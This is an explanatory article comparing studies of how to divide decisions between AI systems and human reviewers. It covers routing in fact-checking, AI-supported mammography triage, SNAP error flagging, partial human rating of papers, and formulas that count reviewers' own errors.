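Without the first row, we couldn't tell whether the clerk adds anything to the AI. The choice of invoices matters, since 80 random checks save $320 while 80 well-chosen ones save $4,100. The table lacks a row for people working alone. If the clerk could enter every invoice by hand for less than $3,900 a week, including the cost of her mistakes, the office wouldn't need the AI.

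Every scheme also has to be tested on the same invoices, because any of them would look good in a week with little handwriting. The comparison has to include the cost of the errors the clerk misses, which is half the total cost of checking all 800 invoices.

Few published tests meet all these conditions. Of the five described here, one is a field trial with real patients and one is an online experiment with paid participants. The other three are calculations based on existing data and assumptions, with no reviewers taking part.

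### Who should decide each case

The most complete comparison is Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true (65% were). They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true without access to the web, and the researchers then calibrated its estimates.

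In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's estimate, x, for every one. From their answers the researchers calculated V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the estimate x. An AI deciding alone would pick the likelier answer and be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. So the AI should decide if

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

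and a person should decide otherwise. At an estimate of 50% the AI is only guessing, but people were right 62% of the time. At 81% the AI is right 81% of the time, and people were right only 79% of the time. The two were equal at estimates of about 33% and 69%, so people should get the statements in between.

V also shows how much to tell people. Suppose the estimate is 24% for half the statements and 81% for the other half. People who see these figures are right 73% and 79% of the time respectively, or 76% on average. If they saw only the overall average, about 52%, they would be right about 63% of the time. V was *convex* (it curves upwards like a bowl), so making the estimates vaguer never raises average accuracy.

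In the second stage, new participants made 80,000 judgements, and each worked under all five policies below. The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
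| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

The predictions came from V as measured in the first stage, and all five were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. For example, people who saw no estimate knew only that 65% of the statements were true, so their predicted accuracy was V(65%), or about 67%. They did a little better, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people.

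Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the uncertain ones worked best. This beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and people deciding every case with the AI's help by 2.6 points. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. An estimate near 50% gives a person very little information. Even an ideal statistical combination of people's answers and the AI's estimates would have reached only about 75.3%, so closer teamwork could have added almost nothing.

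Agarwal and colleagues didn't test random routing, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its accuracy. The best policy sent about 45% of the statements to people. Sending them a random 45% would have given an overall accuracy of about 72.8%, slightly worse than using no people at all. People helped only because they received the statements the AI was unsure about.

The gain also took a fair amount of human time. At 20 seconds per statement, a gain of 1.6 points works out at about 21 minutes for each additional right answer. That would be easy to justify for a contract clause but far too much for a marketing draft.

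### Too much trust and too little

When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to copy its answer. They gave its advice too little weight, which seems hard to reconcile with the trials in which physicians and software testers accepted bad AI output.

Agarwal and colleagues trace most of the problem to overconfidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6, where 1 is roughly right. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their slight underweighting of the AI's estimate.

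For example, suppose that true and false statements are equally common and the AI gives odds of 4 to 1 that a statement is true. A participant finds evidence that favors "false" by 2.5 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6 to 1, that the statement is true. With the participants' weights, the odds become 4^0.8 ÷ 2.5^1.6, or about 0.7 to 1, so she wrongly overrules the AI.

If her evidence against the statement had been weaker, at 1.5 to 1, she would have accepted the AI's answer even with the same weights. When that answer is wrong, a trial that includes only cases with wrong advice would count her acceptance as a missed error, but it would leave out the good answers she overruled. The same reviewer can therefore miss many of the AI's errors and still trust it too little on average. In the office's terms, she has a low detection rate and a high rate of false alarms.

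The tasks also differed. Fact-checkers had to state a probability for every statement and learned the right answer each time, whereas someone who clicks to approve a command may never form an opinion of her own, and so have no evidence to overrate. The fact-checking experiment also showed slight signs of people thinking less for themselves. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. Seeing the estimates made their own evidence slightly worse on statements the AI rated below 25%, though it made almost no difference overall.

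The remedy depends on who the reviewers are. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that professional radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI and 0.87 to their own evidence. They judged their own ability about right but distrusted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. Training in trusting AI might have helped the radiologists, but it would have done little good for the fact-checkers.

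### What a better model changes

GPT-4o is now old, but V describes people and not the AI, so Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with another model's estimates and calculate the best policy without a new experiment. They did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which had web access.

Sol alone was right about 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of them to people, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points over full automation. The same method gains 2.3 points for GPT-4o.

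Agarwal and colleagues call the new gain negligible, which is true for the system as a whole, but people also now handle far fewer cases. Sending 100 statements to people instead of letting the AI decide them produces about five more right answers with GPT-4o and about three more with Sol. The benefit of human work per case has therefore fallen by a bit less than half.

Making people decide everything becomes a much worse option, because it would add errors as well as work. If they saw Sol's estimate for every statement and made the final decision themselves, they would be right an estimated 83.0% of the time, 3.4 points less often than Sol alone.

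These are calculations, and they assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol also gave its estimates in words, often as round numbers, which makes them less precise. Of 20 apparent errors by Sol that the researchers examined, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key. If those 20 are typical, Sol was really wrong about only 5% of the statements.

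Fact-checking against public sources is also a task where a person knows little that a model with web access can't find. But the employee who agreed a lower price with a supplier by phone would know something Sol couldn't look up.

### Breast screening

In the fact-checking experiment, a mistake cost the participant 35 cents. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a field trial where mistakes mattered far more. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI.

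In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It never cleared a woman by itself, so the trial compared different amounts of human checking and did not test removing it entirely.

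*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. That means about 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The actual cut in reading workload was 44% in the interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion*.

Unlike most tests of human review, this one could count the errors that everyone missed, because the researchers followed the women for two years and recorded *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings.

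| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The counts are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a negative result, so the higher detection didn't come from raising more false alarms.

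The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the drop in dangerous cancers that radiologists missed. In groups of almost equal size, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced in that time, and finding them early helped only if they would have done harm later. Even if the number appearing in those two years had not fallen, the additional cancers would have raised the share found at screening to 78.4%.

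The rate of interval cancers is a better measure of harm from missed errors. It was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that standard. The safest conclusion is that the scheme cut reading by nearly half without a noticeable increase in missed cancers.

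The trial can't show how much of this came from the routing. The AI group had both the scores and the marks on the images, and no group had only the scores, only the marks, random routing, or AI alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone, which found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reports that result, advises against pooling the two trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

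The score is also less sensitive to interval cancers. *Performance across different versions* reports a retrospective study in which the version of the software used in Sweden gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The other 55% would have gone to one reader. Many of them were probably invisible at the time, since ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that screening had found, but did no better on interval cancers.

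### Showing reviewers where to look

Both of these schemes send a person the whole case. A scheme can also tell her which part to examine.

American states pay out food assistance through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP. From October 2027, a state will have to bear part of the benefit costs if its overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of the benefits it pays. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways for staff to check cases before the money goes out:

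- A statistical model ranks the cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest ones for errors.
- A language model reads the case files and flags specific discrepancies for reviewers to check.
- Reviewers check the flags in the riskiest cases first, then search the cases that have no flags.

The simulation used government records of real payment errors. Of the 27 states (counting Washington, D.C.) that started at or above 6%, the combined scheme brought 26 below that level, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. In states where both the combined scheme and risk scores alone succeeded, using risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

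AI flags alone were not enough because some errors can't be detected from the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In California, the flags quickly brought the error rate below 6%, but in Massachusetts the rate was still too high once the flags turned up no more errors.

The size of the saving depends heavily on the assumptions, and nobody has tested such a flagging system on SNAP cases. Chohlas-Wood assumes that it flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags are real, and that a reviewer needs five minutes per flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. At those rates, a reviewer would make about 7.7 successful checks an hour. Searching one part of a case without a flag takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time if there is an error. Even if every part searched contained an error, the reviewer would make only three successful checks an hour, less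 than half the rate with flags.

Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, and the combined scheme remained cheaper in most states. If reviewers knew exactly which cases contained an error, but not where, risk-based review would still cost three times as much as the combined scheme. If searching one part of a case took five minutes instead of ten, risk-based review would cost 3.5 times as much. But in a case study cited in the paper, experienced staff checked two parts, earned and unearned income, in under five minutes total. At that speed, risk-based review might cost less than twice as much.

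The simulation counts reviewers' failures at assumed rates. It also assumes that reviewers check only what the AI flags in a case and don't search the rest for other errors. This is partly why Washington, D.C. didn't get below 6%. An alternative that included a search of the unflagged parts of those cases brought all 27 below the threshold, but usually cost more.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, extended the idea of partial checking. They tried to predict the average score that human reviewers had given each of about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2019 and 2021. A language model rated every paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. The scheme then replaced a few of these ratings with human ones, and a statistical model predicted the score from the combined ratings.

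When asked directly for a score, GPT-5-mini was off by 1.9 points on average. A prediction based on its ratings of ten aspects was off by about 0.7. Adding human ratings on one well-chosen aspect reduced the error to less than 0.55. With human ratings on two or three aspects, the prediction was about as accurate as one based on human ratings of all ten. The claim that 20% to 30% of the human information was enough is based on this result. With a weaker AI model, reaching that accuracy took human ratings on four or five aspects.

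The best aspects to ask people about were those where their ratings were hard to predict from the AI's and mattered for the final score. Asking about the aspects where people and the AI disagreed most worked less well, because they can disagree about things that hardly affect the decision. The scheme most often chose rigour of the evidence and originality. Using the same aspects for every paper worked better than choosing them separately for each one, probably because 3,400 papers were too few to learn how to tailor the choice.

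Still, the study doesn't show that a quarter of the work would be enough for peer review. Tan and colleagues had a language model extract the human ratings from existing full reviews, rather than asking reviewers to rate only two aspects. A reviewer who has to judge the rigour of a paper's evidence must read most of the paper anyway. The ratings and the target score also came from the same reviewers, so the test measures how well a few of their opinions predict their overall opinion, not whether that opinion was right.

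### Counting the reviewer's errors

Many tests of routing treat a case as solved once it reaches a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include the person's mistakes in the calculation. If the AI's answer is accepted without review in a share C of cases, and is right in a share A of those, the reliability of the whole system is

C × A + (1 − C) × H

where H is the probability that a reviewed case ends up right.

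They applied this to 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a confidence level with each answer, and cases below a threshold went to review. They used half of the 750 cases to set the threshold and the other half to test whether the system as a whole would be right at least 76% of the time, allowing for chance.

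Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Sonnet 5 met the target with 29.6% of cases sent to review, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds to reach 81% on the first half of the cases, as a safety margin. Random routing would have had to send nearly half the cases to review to reach 81% with either system, by their formula.

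For Sonnet 5, the calculation on the test cases was roughly

70.4% × 83.7% + 29.6% × 90% = 85.6%

READY accounts for reviewer errors, but its 90% figure for reviewer accuracy is an assumption, as no clinician reviewed any of these cases. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the AI's accepted answers are right less often, no threshold can make the whole system more than 90% reliable. Reviewer accuracy, H, may be lower in practice because reviewers get the cases that are hard for the AI.

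Chatrath and colleagues therefore also calculate the lowest H at which each system passes, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because it sent them only 10.9% of its cases.

H differs from the detection rate because it also counts answers that were already right when the reviewer approved them. Suppose the AI is right in half of the cases it sends to review. If a reviewer never overrules a right answer and catches a third of the errors, as the physicians did with AI-drafted replies, H is about 67%. That is slightly too low for Sonnet 5 to pass and far too low for GPT-5.4. If she caught two thirds of the errors, H would be about 83%, and both would pass.
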